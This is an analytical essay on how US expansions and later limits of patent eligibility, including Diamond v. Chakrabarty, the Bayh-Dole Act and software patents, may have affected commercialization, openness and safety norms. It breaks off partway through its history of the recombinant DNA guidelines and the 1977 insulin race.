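# How Past Expansions of Patent Eligibility Shaped Safety Norms in Biotechnology and Software

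## The legal changes and the question they raise

Patent eligibility rules determine which kinds of things a person can patent. In the United States, eligibility expanded for about twenty years from 1980. The Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms and on industrial processes run by computer, and a lower court extended them to financial software. Congress also let universities own inventions that their researchers had made with federal money. Between 2010 and 2014, the Supreme Court partly reversed the expansion of eligibility. Most of the debate since has been about whether these changes produced more inventions, but they may also have affected how carefully people worked with the new organisms and programs, and how much information they shared with one another. The Supreme Court briefly gave an opinion on that in 1980 that is specific enough to check.

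### What a patent gives, and what the inventor gives back

A patent lets its holder sue anyone who makes, uses, sells or imports the invention in the United States without permission, including someone who thought of it independently. US law has almost no exemption for researchers. A patent now lasts 20 years from the application; in 1980 it lasted 17 years from the grant. The holder can also sell permission, called a license. An exclusive license goes to only one party, while a nonexclusive license can go to any number. A patent does not give its holder permission to use the invention. A company with a patent on a drug still needs the drug regulator's approval to sell it, and the patent examiner does not decide whether the drug is safe enough to sell.

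*Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform* (Hickey, 2022), a legal survey written for Congress, explains that an invention must be of an eligible kind, useful, new, nonobvious and adequately described to receive a patent. Section 101 of the Patent Act defines the eligible kinds as "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter," wording close to what Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1793. Because this wording is so broad, the real limits come from judges, who have long refused patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas.

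Patent eligibility is easy to confuse with novelty and nonobviousness. If a scientist alters a bacterium to digest oil, eligibility concerns whether a living thing can be patented at all. The claim would fail for lack of novelty if somebody had already described the same bacterium, and for obviousness if any competent microbiologist would have seen it as the next step. An idea can pass two of these tests and fail the third. Einstein's equation relating mass and energy was new and far from obvious, but the Supreme Court has used it as an example of something he could not have patented.

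In return for the exclusive right, the inventor must publish an application that teaches a skilled reader how to make and use the invention, including the best way the inventor knows of doing so. When the patent expires, anyone may use what it describes. This bargain matters for safety partly because the applicant has to explain how to make the invention work but has no general duty to explain what might go wrong with it. The disclosure also comes late. In 1980 the Patent Office kept an application confidential until it granted the patent, and since late 2000 it has published most applications 18 months after filing. Before filing, an inventor has a reason to keep quiet, since a public description can destroy the novelty of the claim. US law allows inventors to file within a year of their own publication, but many other countries do not.

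A trade secret, unlike a patent, requires no filing or public disclosure. The owner shares it only with people who have promised to keep it confidential, and the protection lasts as long as the secret does. The owner can sue someone who obtains the secret by theft or breach of confidence, but not a rival who discovers it independently or by taking apart a product bought on the open market. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to keep protecting trade secrets alongside federal patents, so a firm can often choose between the two.

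Whether a firm chooses patents or secrecy depends on its industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act*, patents are critical for drugs, because a chemist can analyse a pill and reproduce it, while makers of semiconductors and aircraft benefit more from secrecy and from being first. A bacterium that breeds is at least as easy to copy as a pill, but a software company can sell a program to millions of people and keep its source code, the version that programmers read and write, secret. If courts withdraw patents from a field, its firms may therefore share more or keep more secret.

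### The widening and the retreat

Nine events mark the change in eligibility.

| Year | Decision or grant | What it allowed or barred |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, Supreme Court | Allowed a patent on a live bacterium altered by a scientist |
| 1981 | *Diamond v. Diehr*, Supreme Court | Allowed a patent on a rubber-curing process that uses an equation and a programmed computer |
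| 1985 | *Ex parte Hibberd*, Patent Office appeals board | Allowed ordinary patents on plants, in a case about maize |
| 1988 | Harvard's mouse patent, Patent Office | Allowed the first US patent on an animal, a mouse engineered to be prone to cancer |
| 1998 | *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial*, Federal Circuit | Allowed a patent on a computer system for running pooled mutual funds |
| 2001 | *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred*, Supreme Court | Confirmed that ordinary patents can cover plants, despite separate plant statutes |
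| 2012 | *Mayo v. Prometheus*, Supreme Court | Barred a patent on a method of adjusting a drug's dose from measurements in the blood |
| 2013 | *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, Supreme Court | Barred patents on human DNA merely isolated from the body |
| 2014 | *Alice v. CLS Bank*, Supreme Court | Barred a patent on using a computer to reduce settlement risk in financial trades |

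The Supreme Court at first refused software patents. It rejected a method of converting numbers from one code to another in 1972 and a method of updating alarm limits in a chemical plant in 1978, in both cases because the inventor had added little beyond mathematics. Diehr's rubber process also relied on a known equation, but the Court allowed it, reasoning that he claimed a way of turning raw rubber into cured rubber and left others free to use the equation elsewhere. The Court then decided no major eligibility case for nearly thirty years.

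In 1982 Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit to hear patent appeals from the whole country, which had previously gone to regional courts that often disagreed. The new court absorbed the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which had already ruled in favor of patents on microorganisms. Judge Giles Rich wrote that ruling and, in 1998, the Federal Circuit's *State Street* decision, which held that a computer's transformation of data was eligible if it gave "a useful, concrete and tangible result." The Congressional Research Service's *Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform* (2026) describes section 101 as rarely a barrier to a patent under the Federal Circuit's decisions of the 1990s.

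The Supreme Court restored limits on patent eligibility in a series of cases, starting in 2010 when it rejected claims to a method for hedging price risk. Judges now ask whether a claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it is, they look for an inventive addition, which must be more than routine steps or an ordinary computer. This test still applied in January 2026, after the Court had declined dozens of requests to revisit it.

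### Universities and federal money

The Bayh-Dole Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in December 1980, governs who owns patents and did not change what can be patented. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* (2012), it lets universities, other nonprofits and small firms choose to keep title to inventions they make with federal funds. An owner must report the invention to the agency that paid for it, file for a patent on time and give the government a free license. Universities must share royalties with the inventor and spend the rest on research or education. Agencies may withhold information about an invention from the public for a reasonable time to allow for the filing of a patent application.

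The Act's one relevant reference to safety is in its march-in rights, which let the funding agency force the owner to license others. One ground for using them is "health or safety needs" that the owner and its licensees have not reasonably met. That ground concerns supply, as when a useful product is not reaching people who need it. It gives the agency no control over how a laboratory handles a dangerous organism.

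Before 1980, universities could own federally funded inventions, but the terms varied by agency, and a House committee counted 26 different policies. *Private Parts* (Sampat, 2003), a history of academic patenting, traces how the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the parent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), came to sign institutional patent agreements, which gave a university first claim on inventions from the department's grants. The department signed a few in the 1950s and then stopped. It revived them in 1968, after two reports found that drug companies had stopped screening compounds from NIH-funded chemists for fear of losing their own patent rights. Between 1969 and 1977 it granted agreements to 72 universities and other nonprofits. The National Science Foundation started a similar program in 1973, and the Defense Department had its own arrangements.

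The terms were tighter than those of the later Act. In *Letter from Charles B. Brown to William H. Young* (1968), Brown sent the University of Wisconsin a draft agreement on the department's behalf. Under the draft, a university would normally license nonexclusively. It could grant an exclusive license only if needed to bring the invention to market, and for no more than three years from the first sale or eight years from the license, whichever ended sooner. The university had to make its "best effort" to publish the inventions on which it had applied for patents, and the government could issue licenses itself where public health, safety or welfare required it.

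Bayh-Dole dropped the preference for nonexclusive licenses and did not require funding agreements to include a duty to publish. It kept a time limit on exclusive licenses to larger companies, but Congress removed that in 1984. It also turned an arrangement that officials could tighten into a legal right. The universities wanted this because the department had begun to reconsider its policy in 1977 and had left 30 petitions for patent rights pending. Sampat thinks that university patenting would probably have kept growing without the Act, and that one of the Act's main effects was on attitudes. Harvard, Yale, Johns Hopkins and other universities had forbidden patents on biomedical research until the 1970s, and administrators had seen licensing income as a possible embarrassment. After 1980, licensing income became a sign of enterprise. According to Sampat, no witness at the hearings on the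 bill discussed the risks to the norms of academic science.

### The Chakrabarty Court on hazard

The first case in the expansion of patent eligibility was also the one in which the Supreme Court heard an argument about danger. Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, applied in 1972 for patents related to a *Pseudomonas* bacterium. He had given it several plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome, so that one organism could break down several components of crude oil. He moved the plasmids by natural transfer between bacteria, not by recombinant DNA techniques, which join DNA from different sources and copy it inside a living cell. The examiner allowed his claims to the method of making the bacterium and to a mixture of bacteria and floating straw for treating oil spills, but refused the claims to the bacterium itself, partly because it was alive.

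In defending the refusal, the government's lawyers pointed to the risks of genetic engineering. Their reply brief in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (McCree and Nakamura, 1980) quoted the inventor himself. Chakrabarty had written in 1978 that spreading the bacterium in the quantities needed for a spill might upset the local ecology, and he had advised toxicity tests before any large-scale manufacture. He had also destroyed another engineered strain because he feared its effect in the human intestine. Genentech, a young biotechnology company that supported his claim, cited the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert as saying that such worries had nearly vanished. The government's lawyers answered that Gilbert chaired the scientific board of Biogen, a company set up to profit from the technology.

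In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a 5–4 majority that a genetically engineered bacterium was eligible for a patent because it was a product of human ingenuity unlike anything found in nature. He gave two answers to the argument that genetic research was dangerous. The first was that refusing patents would probably not end the research or its dangers, since scientists had done a great deal of it before anyone could be sure of protection. Patents might speed the work up or slow it down, he wrote, "but that is all." The second, which he called more important, was that judges were not competent to weigh the dangers. That was the job of Congress and the executive, which could investigate and then choose. As evidence that they had already acted, he cited in a footnote the safety guidelines that NIH issued in 1976 for research it sponsored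 and relaxed in 1978.

Burger also pointed out that if Congress disliked the result, it could exclude engineered organisms from patent protection or write a special statute for them. His example of an exclusion was the bar on patents for inventions useful solely for using nuclear material or atomic energy in an atomic weapon. The weapons exclusion is narrow, and elsewhere in the opinion Burger listed the nuclear reactor of Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard among the great patented inventions.

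Justice William Brennan, joined by three colleagues, argued in dissent that Congress had already settled the matter. They reasoned that the special acts Congress passed for plants in 1930 and 1970 would have been pointless if section 101 already covered living things, and noted that the 1970 act expressly excluded bacteria. Brennan agreed that the future of research was not at stake, because Chakrabarty would keep his patents on the process. He alluded to the hazards only in saying that courts should be especially slow to extend patents where the subject "uniquely implicates matters of public concern."

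Nobody on the Court disputed Burger's claim about what patents do, and the outcome did not depend on it. Read literally, the claim is a prediction that granting or withholding patents would change the pace of research and nothing else about it. Scientists would take the same precautions and report the same accidents, companies would lobby for the same rules, and outsiders would find it as easy or as hard to test a product. The majority's evidence, that research had gone on without assured patents, supports the first half of the prediction, but the majority gave no evidence that everything else would stay the same.

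There are reasons to doubt the claim even before looking at the record. Pace can affect safety if companies move faster than regulators can write rules. The majority's view that courts settle ownership and politicians settle risk also assumes that patent ownership doesn't influence the politicians. The exchange over Gilbert suggests otherwise, since people with a financial interest in the technology were already offering reassurance about its dangers. But that interest may not have changed what they said. Gilbert may have believed his own reassurances, and scientists with no financial stake may have agreed with him.

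### Safety norms, openness and three tests of cause

Safety norms are a field's shared expectations about taking precautions, reporting hazards and harms, and letting outsiders check the work. They can be written rules or habits that colleagues enforce by disapproval. Openness means publishing promptly and sharing data and materials. Safety norms and openness overlap because a scientist who hides everything will also hide accidents, and outsiders need the data and materials to check the work.

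Openness and precaution can vary independently, and sometimes they conflict. Harry Steenbock, a University of Wisconsin scientist who found in the 1920s how to raise the vitamin D content of food by irradiation, patented the method over the objections of colleagues. According to Sampat, he wanted to control quality, because without a patent unqualified firms could use the process badly and hurt people. The patent reduced openness but may have improved precaution. Chakrabarty, however, described the dangers of his own bacterium in print while his patent application was pending. A laboratory could also delay every paper by six months for its patent lawyers and still keep every organism properly contained. A survey showing that patent-minded biologists share fewer materials is therefore evidence about openness. Evidence on whether they also take fewer precautions has to come from accidents,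 containment, inspections and reports of harm.

Evidence of a change in conduct still leaves open what caused it. Three tests help, and none is decisive alone.

The timing test is whether conduct changed after the law did. 1980 is a poor dividing line because the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals had already ruled in favor of patents on microorganisms in 1977 and 1979, and by the government's count, examiners had granted three patents since 1967 that clearly claimed new organisms. NIH relaxed its guidelines before the Supreme Court ruled, although companies may have been counting on a favorable ruling by then. Other things also changed in those years. The Congressional Research Service mentions venture capital, a tax credit for research and growing federal funding for biomedicine, and warns that it is hard to say which concerns come from Bayh-Dole and which from the research environment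 as a whole.

Comparisons with places or products that lack the patent avoid some of these problems. Canada's Supreme Court refused in 2002 to allow a patent on the Harvard mouse itself, so the same animal had a different legal status in Canada and the United States. Within one country, researchers can compare patented genes or products with unpatented ones. That comparison is prone to selection bias, because companies patent what they expect to be valuable, and valuable things attract more money, rivals and scrutiny whether or not they are patented.

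The last test is whether behavior changed after the decisions of 2012 to 2014 withdrew patent eligibility from some inventions. If patents were causing a behavior, it should have weakened once they were gone. The general growth of an industry would not easily explain such a change, since growth rarely reverses at the moment a court rules. But habits can outlast the incentive that formed them, and a company that loses a patent may turn to secrecy and behave much as before. A reversal is therefore fairly strong evidence that patents mattered, while the absence of one is only weak evidence that they did not.

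## Whether the changes sped up commercialization

Chief Justice Burger allowed that patents might speed up research, and laboratories in a hurry may take fewer precautions. If the legal changes of 1980 did not bring products to market sooner, they did not weaken precautions in this way, although patents could still affect secrecy or control over testing. The evidence is better for universities than for companies, because researchers can count university patents and licenses. But a patented invention may never become a product, and companies sometimes used a university's invention before the university held a patent on it.

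### How biotechnology began

The venture capitalist Robert Swanson and the biochemist Herbert Boyer founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with recombinant DNA. In 1978 its scientists and their collaborators at the City of Hope medical center made human insulin in bacteria. The Supreme Court ruled for Chakrabarty in June 1980. Genentech went public that October. President Carter signed the Bayh-Dole Act on December 12, and it took effect in July 1981.

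Genentech therefore did not start, or set out to make insulin, because of the ruling or the Act. Its founders are also unlikely to have been counting on patents for living things, because the first appeals court ruling in favor of patents on microorganisms came a year after the company was founded. Genentech could protect much of its work without such patents. Patent law already covered chemical products and methods of making them, and the examiner had allowed Chakrabarty's method claims. A claim to the organism itself adds protection against a rival who makes the same organism in some other way.

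The ruling could still have had an effect later. Four months after the decision, Genentech's shares went on sale at $35 and reached $88 within an hour. Investors may have paid more because the Court had removed a legal doubt, and Genentech had cared enough about the case to file a brief. They may also have been excited about insulin, and one share offering is not enough to separate the two explanations. It is harder to tell whether the legal changes drew in more companies and money during the 1980s. For the Bayh-Dole Act, the best evidence comes from the universities' own records.

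### University patents before and after 1980

Universities patented much more after 1980. *Numbers, Quality, and Entry* (Mowery and Ziedonis 2001) reports that the 100 universities with the largest research budgets received 177 US patents in 1974, 196 in 1979, 408 in 1984 and 1,004 in 1989. The 1979 figure is probably low because the Patent Office ran short of money to print patents that year, but this cannot account for a fivefold rise in a decade. The rise also went against the general trend. Between 1975 and 1990, universities went from 57 to 96 patents per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, while the figure for all US patenting fell from 780 to 429.

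University patenting had also grown before the Bayh-Dole Act, though unevenly. *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* (Abdulla and Corrigan, 2023) reports that the annual number of academic patents roughly quadrupled in the 15 years before Congress passed the Act.

To get better evidence of causation, Mowery and Ziedonis compared 1975–79 with 1984–88 at Stanford and the University of California, both of which were licensing inventions well before 1980.

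| Measure | 1975–79 | 1984–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions reported per year, California | 140 | 237 |
| Inventions reported per year, Stanford | 74 | 149 |
| Reported inventions that led to a patent application, California | 24% | 31% |
| Applications that led to a patent, California | 62% | 44% |
| Patents licensed, California | 25% | 35% |
| Patents licensed, Stanford | 63% | 64% |
| Licenses that earned royalties, California | 84% | 47% |
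| Licenses that earned royalties, Stanford (without software) | 90% | 76% |

Researchers at both universities reported far more inventions in the later period, but the rise began before the Act. California's largest one-year percentage increase came in 1978–79. Stanford's numbers jumped between 1979 and 1980, which Mowery and Ziedonis treat as stronger evidence that the Act had an effect. But Carter signed the Act less than three weeks before the end of 1980, so it could have influenced that jump only if people anticipated it.

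Much of the growth came from biomedical inventions, which made up 33% of California's reports in the first period and 60% in the second. Their share had been climbing since the mid-1970s. Mowery and Ziedonis attribute this to scientific advances and to federal money for molecular biology, which grew from the 1960s and again with President Nixon's "War on Cancer." They call the Act "an important, but not a determinative, factor" and think much of the increase in biomedical patenting would have happened without it.

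The clearest change after 1980 was that the universities marketed their inventions harder. California sought patents on a larger share of the inventions its researchers reported, and the Patent Office granted a smaller share of its applications. The university also licensed more of its patents, but fewer of the licenses earned any income. Later inventors cited the two universities' patents as often as before, relative to comparable company patents, so the inventions had probably not become less important.

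The Act also brought new universities into patenting. The number of universities with licensing offices rose from 25 in 1980 to 200 in 1990. Columbia University had left patenting to its professors and had prohibited patents on medical inventions until 1975. It adopted a new policy on the day the Act took effect, and by 1995 it was earning over $30 million a year from licenses. Columbia's success was unusual, however. Patents from inexperienced universities were cited less often by later patents than those from experienced ones, so part of the growth in university patenting after 1980 consisted of less important patents.

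Professors may also have turned toward more applied work, but there is little evidence on this. Mowery, Nelson and colleagues (2001), in *The growth of patenting and licensing by U.S. universities*, argued that such a shift would be hard to identify, because commercial activity grew most in fields like biotechnology, where researchers already did basic research with practical uses in mind.

More patents and licenses do not necessarily mean that more inventions reached the market, because universities can license inventions that companies already use. Sampat gives the example of cotransformation, a way of inserting foreign genes into animal cells that Richard Axel developed at Columbia. Companies were using it soon after it appeared in the scientific literature and before Columbia had a patent. Columbia then threatened to sue them unless they took licenses. Companies had also adopted the Cohen-Boyer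 recombinant DNA technique before they needed a license for it. By 2003, when Sampat wrote, the two inventions had earned close to 15% of all university royalties since the Act.

Sampat also cites a survey in which industrial research managers ranked publications, conferences and informal conversation above patents and licenses as ways of learning from universities. Patents mattered more to drug companies than to other firms, but even drug companies relied heavily on the open channels.

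### The claim about 28,000 patents

Supporters of the Act often argue that the government wasted the inventions it owned. In 1976 a Commerce Department official testified that companies had licensed only about 5% of the 28,000 patents held by federal agencies, and that the rest were "doing no good to anybody." Abdulla and Corrigan note that these figures proved hard to corroborate. Supporters still repeat them or similar ones. *The Bayh-Dole Act Turns 30*, for example, puts the share licensed at under 4% in 1978.

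The article also gives a reason for the low figure. An agency would license an invention to anyone on the same terms, so a company that paid to develop it could expect rivals to license it later without taking the same risk. Agencies also had no relationship with the inventor, whose help a company usually needs to turn an early laboratory result into a product. Frederick Cottrell, a Berkeley chemist who patented a device for removing pollution from smoke, made a similar argument in 1912. This is a sensible account of why exclusive rights might matter, but the 28,000 patents are poor evidence for it.

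Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor, criticized the use of the 5% figure in 1996, and Sampat sets out her criticism. The figure came from a 1976 report by a federal council on science policy. Research for the Defense Department had produced 63% of the patents in the council's sample, and 83% of those in a study by the consulting firm Harbridge House that witnesses at the hearings also cited. The Defense Department readily let contractors keep patent rights, so the patents it owned were mostly ones its contractors had turned down, presumably because they saw little money in them. Most of the inventions came from private companies, so they are weak evidence about universities. Harbridge House had warned that its data did not settle who should own such patents.

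Eisenberg's criticism is convincing, but there is better evidence for the supporters' case. The University of California licensed about 25% of its patents from the late 1970s, and Stanford about 63%, both well above the government's rate. This comparison has a selection problem too, because universities choose what to patent. It also concerns a kind of ownership that both universities already had before the Act.

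Stronger evidence is that drug companies stopped screening compounds from NIH-funded chemists after the health department began in 1962 to require agreements that limited the companies' patent rights. The companies had routinely screened such compounds for free in the 1940s and 1950s. But institutional patent agreements had already dealt with part of this problem in 1968, twelve years before the Act.

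### What defenders and critics count

Defenders also point to outcomes since 1980. Abdulla and Corrigan cite a count of more than 11,000 startups from university research between 1995 and 2017. The largest claims come from *Measuring the Impact of American Innovation* (2026), a report by the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which campaigns for the Act. It uses nearly three decades of surveys by AUTM, the association of university licensing managers, to credit university licensing with trillions of dollars in economic activity and millions of job-years. *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026) is a news report of the total. Inside Higher Ed's *Ep. 218* (2026), a podcast interview with the coalition's director, comes with a list of discoveries credited to the Act, including Google's search engine and tests for cervical cancer.

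The people who gathered and published these figures have a stake in them, but the main weakness is that the figures are totals, so they include startups and sales that would have existed under the older agreements. Google's founders were students at Stanford, which had run a licensing office since 1970. Columbia's royalties on Axel's method would count toward the total, although companies needed no help from Columbia's licensing office to start using it. Measuring what the Act added would require an estimate of what would have happened without it.

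Abdulla and Corrigan counted 1,635 federally funded patents in 1981 and 7,911 in 2020, but such patents made up between 1.5% and 2.6% of all US patents in any year. In biotechnology, their share was about 15%, so if the Act sped up commercialization in any industry, biotechnology is the most likely one.

Some critics argue that the Bayh-Dole Act slowed commercialization. In *Is the Bayh-Dole Act Stifling Biomedical Innovation?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), Albert Link, John Scott and Robert Danziger reported that small NIH-funded companies that worked with a university were less likely to bring a product to market than similar companies that did not, and less likely to keep the staff they had hired for the project. They blame patent disputes and exclusive licenses that restrict the use of knowledge. That may be part of the explanation, but all the companies they compared operated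 under the Act, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. A company may also seek out a university because its project is unusually hard. They also write that the Act requires universities to seek patents, when it only allows them to. The National Research Council's *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011) found no consensus about the effects of university licensing, and later work has not produced one.

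These figures are now part of a current policy dispute. In September 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the government take a share of what universities earn from patents on federally funded research, and suggested half. The original Bayh-Dole bill would also have made universities pay back part of their licensing income, but negotiators dropped this requirement because they could not agree on where the money should go and feared that collecting it would cost more than it brought in.

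As of October 2026, universities still owned these inventions, though Inside Higher Ed wrote that changes to research funding policy could upend the Act. In July, Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies as a condition* that the Commerce Department planned to require shares in seven technology firms in return for federal funding. The coalition's director, Joseph Allen (2026), has argued in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* against running federal research like a government venture fund.

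A claim on half the income might not raise much money. Sampat reported that licensing brought in less than 5% of universities' research funds around 2000, that a tenth of the major research universities received over 60% of the licensing income, and that most universities probably lost money on licensing after costs. The claim could still change how much effort people put into commercializing their work.

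### What happened in Norway

A 2003 reform in Norway offers some evidence on how inventors respond when they lose part of their rights. Until then, Norwegian academics owned their inventions outright under a rule called the "professor's privilege." The reform gave universities the majority of the rights, much as American universities have. Hvide and Jones (2018) studied the change using comprehensive data on Norwegian workers, companies and patents. The rates at which university researchers started companies and patented both fell by about 50%, and the quality of their startups and patents also declined.

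The drop in Norway was large and followed one identifiable change in the law, so it is better evidence of cause than any of the American before-and-after comparisons. But the Norwegian reform took rights from professors, while the Bayh-Dole Act mainly took them from federal agencies, which were much less able to develop inventions. The result therefore does not imply that commercialization fell in the United States after 1980.

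The Norwegian finding may apply to some American universities. Before the Act, many of them let professors patent their inventions and keep the rights. Columbia claimed those rights in 1981, and in 1994 Stanford began requiring researchers to hand over inventions developed with university resources. If American professors reacted as the Norwegians did, universities that took these rights away may have lost some of what they had gained from the Act.

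### Software before and after patents

The software industry grew quickly before patents were common. Congress considered patents for programs in the 1970s and chose copyright instead, which protects a program's code but not the idea behind it. Companies could also keep their source code secret. After *Diehr* in 1981, the courts gradually relaxed the limits on software patents. According to Bessen and Hunt's *An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (2004), a 1994 Federal Circuit decision, *In re Alapat*, removed much of the remaining doubt about whether software could be patented. US investment in software, before adjusting for inflation, grew 16% a year in the 1980s and 11% a year in the 1990s. Allison, Dunn and Mann found that patents spread through the industry only after the legal doctrine changed.

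By Bessen and Hunt's count, manufacturers obtained 75% of software patents while employing only 11% of programmers and systems analysts. Software publishers obtained 5%, and their executives had told the Patent Office in 1994 that such patents had little value to them.

Patent law has no official category for software, so Bessen and Hunt constructed one. They read a random sample of patents, noted the features software patents shared, and wrote a keyword search that found 130,650 software patents granted between 1976 and 1999. In a check against 400 patents they had classified by hand, about 16% of the patents the search identified were not software patents, and it missed 22% of those that were. Bessen and Hunt then matched the patents to the accounts of US public companies.

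Successful applications for software patents grew 16% a year from 1987 to 1996, far faster than research spending or the number of programmers. Using a statistical model, Bessen and Hunt found that such factors explained less than half of this growth. They think the most likely reason for the rest is that patents had become cheaper to get and more useful to hold.

If patents encourage research, companies for which software patents became more attractive should have spent more on research. Bessen and Hunt tested this by comparing five-year changes in the share of a company's patents that covered software with changes in its research spending as a share of total costs, controlling for the prices of labor, capital and other inputs. In 1991–97, companies that shifted further toward software patents tended to reduce the share of their costs that went to research, relative to other companies. The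 association was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Software patenting was concentrated in industries such as computers, electrical equipment and instruments, where companies collect patents to bargain with rivals or deter lawsuits. Bessen and Hunt suggest that these companies may have been in an arms race, in which each company needs more patents because its rivals have them, and the extra patents lower the return on research.

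In 2003, Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten responded to an earlier draft and pointed out patents that the keyword search had wrongly labeled as software. Bessen and Hunt acknowledged such errors but argued that they did not bias the results. They repeated the analysis using other researchers' definition, based on international patent classes, and again found that companies with more software patents did less research.

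This deals with the labeling problem fairly well but doesn't establish cause. A computer maker with a maturing hardware business might have cut research and patented more software for reasons unrelated to patent law. The sample also leaves out most startups, which patents should help most if they make it easier to raise money. The abstract of the journal version, by Bessen and Hunt (2007), includes the findings on the growth of software patents but no longer includes the one on research spending. This work isn't enough to conclude that software patents slowed research, and it doesn't support the view that they sped it up.

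## The insulin race and the recombinant DNA rules

In 1980, Chief Justice Burger cited the NIH Guidelines as evidence that the government was dealing with the hazards of genetic research. The rules had already been severely tested in 1977, when several laboratories were competing to put the insulin gene into bacteria, which promised a new source of a valuable drug. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were the first to clone the gene, using DNA from rats, but they broke the rules in the process and did not formally report it. They stood to gain a patent and scientific credit, and the rules were confusing.

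### The 1974 pause and Stanford's patent application

Worries about the safety of recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumors, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz and Berg dropped the plan. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz then found an easy way to join DNA from different sources. By June 1972 she had joined the virus's DNA to a plasmid, but she sterilized the product instead of putting it into bacteria.

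Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of UCSF applied the method to bacterial DNA, and by March 1973 they had copied recombinant plasmids inside bacteria. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to copy frog DNA the same way. His experiment suggested that bacteria might one day make animal proteins such as insulin. It also made the hazards more pressing, because the same method could put genes for toxins or tumors into bacteria.

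On July 26, 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists to hold off on giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and on joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The committee also urged caution with any animal DNA and called for an international meeting. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter.

Stanford was already preparing to patent Cohen and Boyer's method. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's technology licensing, had read about the frog experiment in the *New York Times* in May. Cohen hesitated, but agreed after Reimers argued that universities should not leave the profits from their basic research to industry. Stanford applied for the patent in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. Patent law left it little choice about the date, because applications were due within a year of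 publication and Cohen and Boyer's first paper had appeared in November 1973.

Stanford's lawyer then asked the coauthors of the relevant papers to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow refused, and so did Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiment. In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that NIH had mostly paid for, and insisted that other scientists be able to do such research "without restraint by your patent." The institutional patent agreements allowed such patents, but they did not address his objection that other scientists might need Stanford's permission. Helling wrote that even a narrow definition of the inventors would have to include himself, Morrow, Mertz and Ronald Davis, who had worked with Mertz.

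*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg was "horrified" to learn of the filing a few weeks before the meeting he was organizing. According to Yi, Reimers had approached him about patenting the year before, so the idea was not new to him, although the application may have been. Stanford's biochemists met in Berg's office to discuss how it looked for the university to file while its scientists told everyone else to "go slow." They considered giving the invention to the Research Corporation, an outside body, or abandoning the patent. Stanford went ahead, and its lawyer tried to calm critics by saying that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally.

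The meeting opened on February 24, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center in California. Few participants knew about the patent application, and when Helling asked Cohen about it there, Cohen would not discuss it. Cobb thinks that if the news had spread, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quick. That is plausible, and it would mean that Asilomar's reputation for openness depended partly on most participants not knowing about the application.

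There is no sign that the Cohen-Boyer patent made anyone less careful. It covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had finished before the voluntary pause began. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for the US bioethics commission in 1997, found no known violation of the pause.

Mertz had the materials to attempt the first gene cloning but gave up the experiment for safety reasons, and she received no share of the invention. The patent rewarded Cohen and Boyer, who had gone ahead. They had avoided tumor viruses, so they did not get ahead by doing what she had refused to do. Still, a student watching these events could have concluded that caution meant losing the reward, as it can with scientific credit, which also goes to whoever finishes first.

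### The rules and the competitors

On the day the Asilomar meeting ended, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted the meeting's draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued the full Guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment based on its hazard. The levels ranged from P1, which required little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which was for dangerous or human genetic material and required something like a military germ warfare laboratory.

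The Guidelines also restricted the vector, the DNA, usually a plasmid, that carries a gene into a bacterium. A laboratory could use only vectors that NIH had certified for the type of experiment. The NIH director certified a vector after the RAC had reviewed it and recommended approval.

Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, identifies three main groups working on insulin. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF, and Boyer, also at UCSF, led the third for his company, Genentech. Stern doubts that "race" fully describes their work, because the groups had different goals. Gilbert told him that insulin was one application of general methods his laboratory was developing, and Rutter was studying how the pancreas develops. Both also had students to train. Genentech had no income and needed a product to survive.

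Commercial rights were essential to Genentech but only one of several rewards for the university groups, so if patents were the main reason for cutting corners, Genentech would be the most likely to have done so.

### The breach at UCSF

By January 1977 NIH had certified only two vectors for use with mammalian DNA. Rutter later testified that his scientists could not get one of them to work and had delayed their research while waiting for something better. Boyer's laboratory had built a new plasmid, pBR322, which was much easier to use. Its designers also expected it to be safer, because it was less likely to pass from one bacterium to another.

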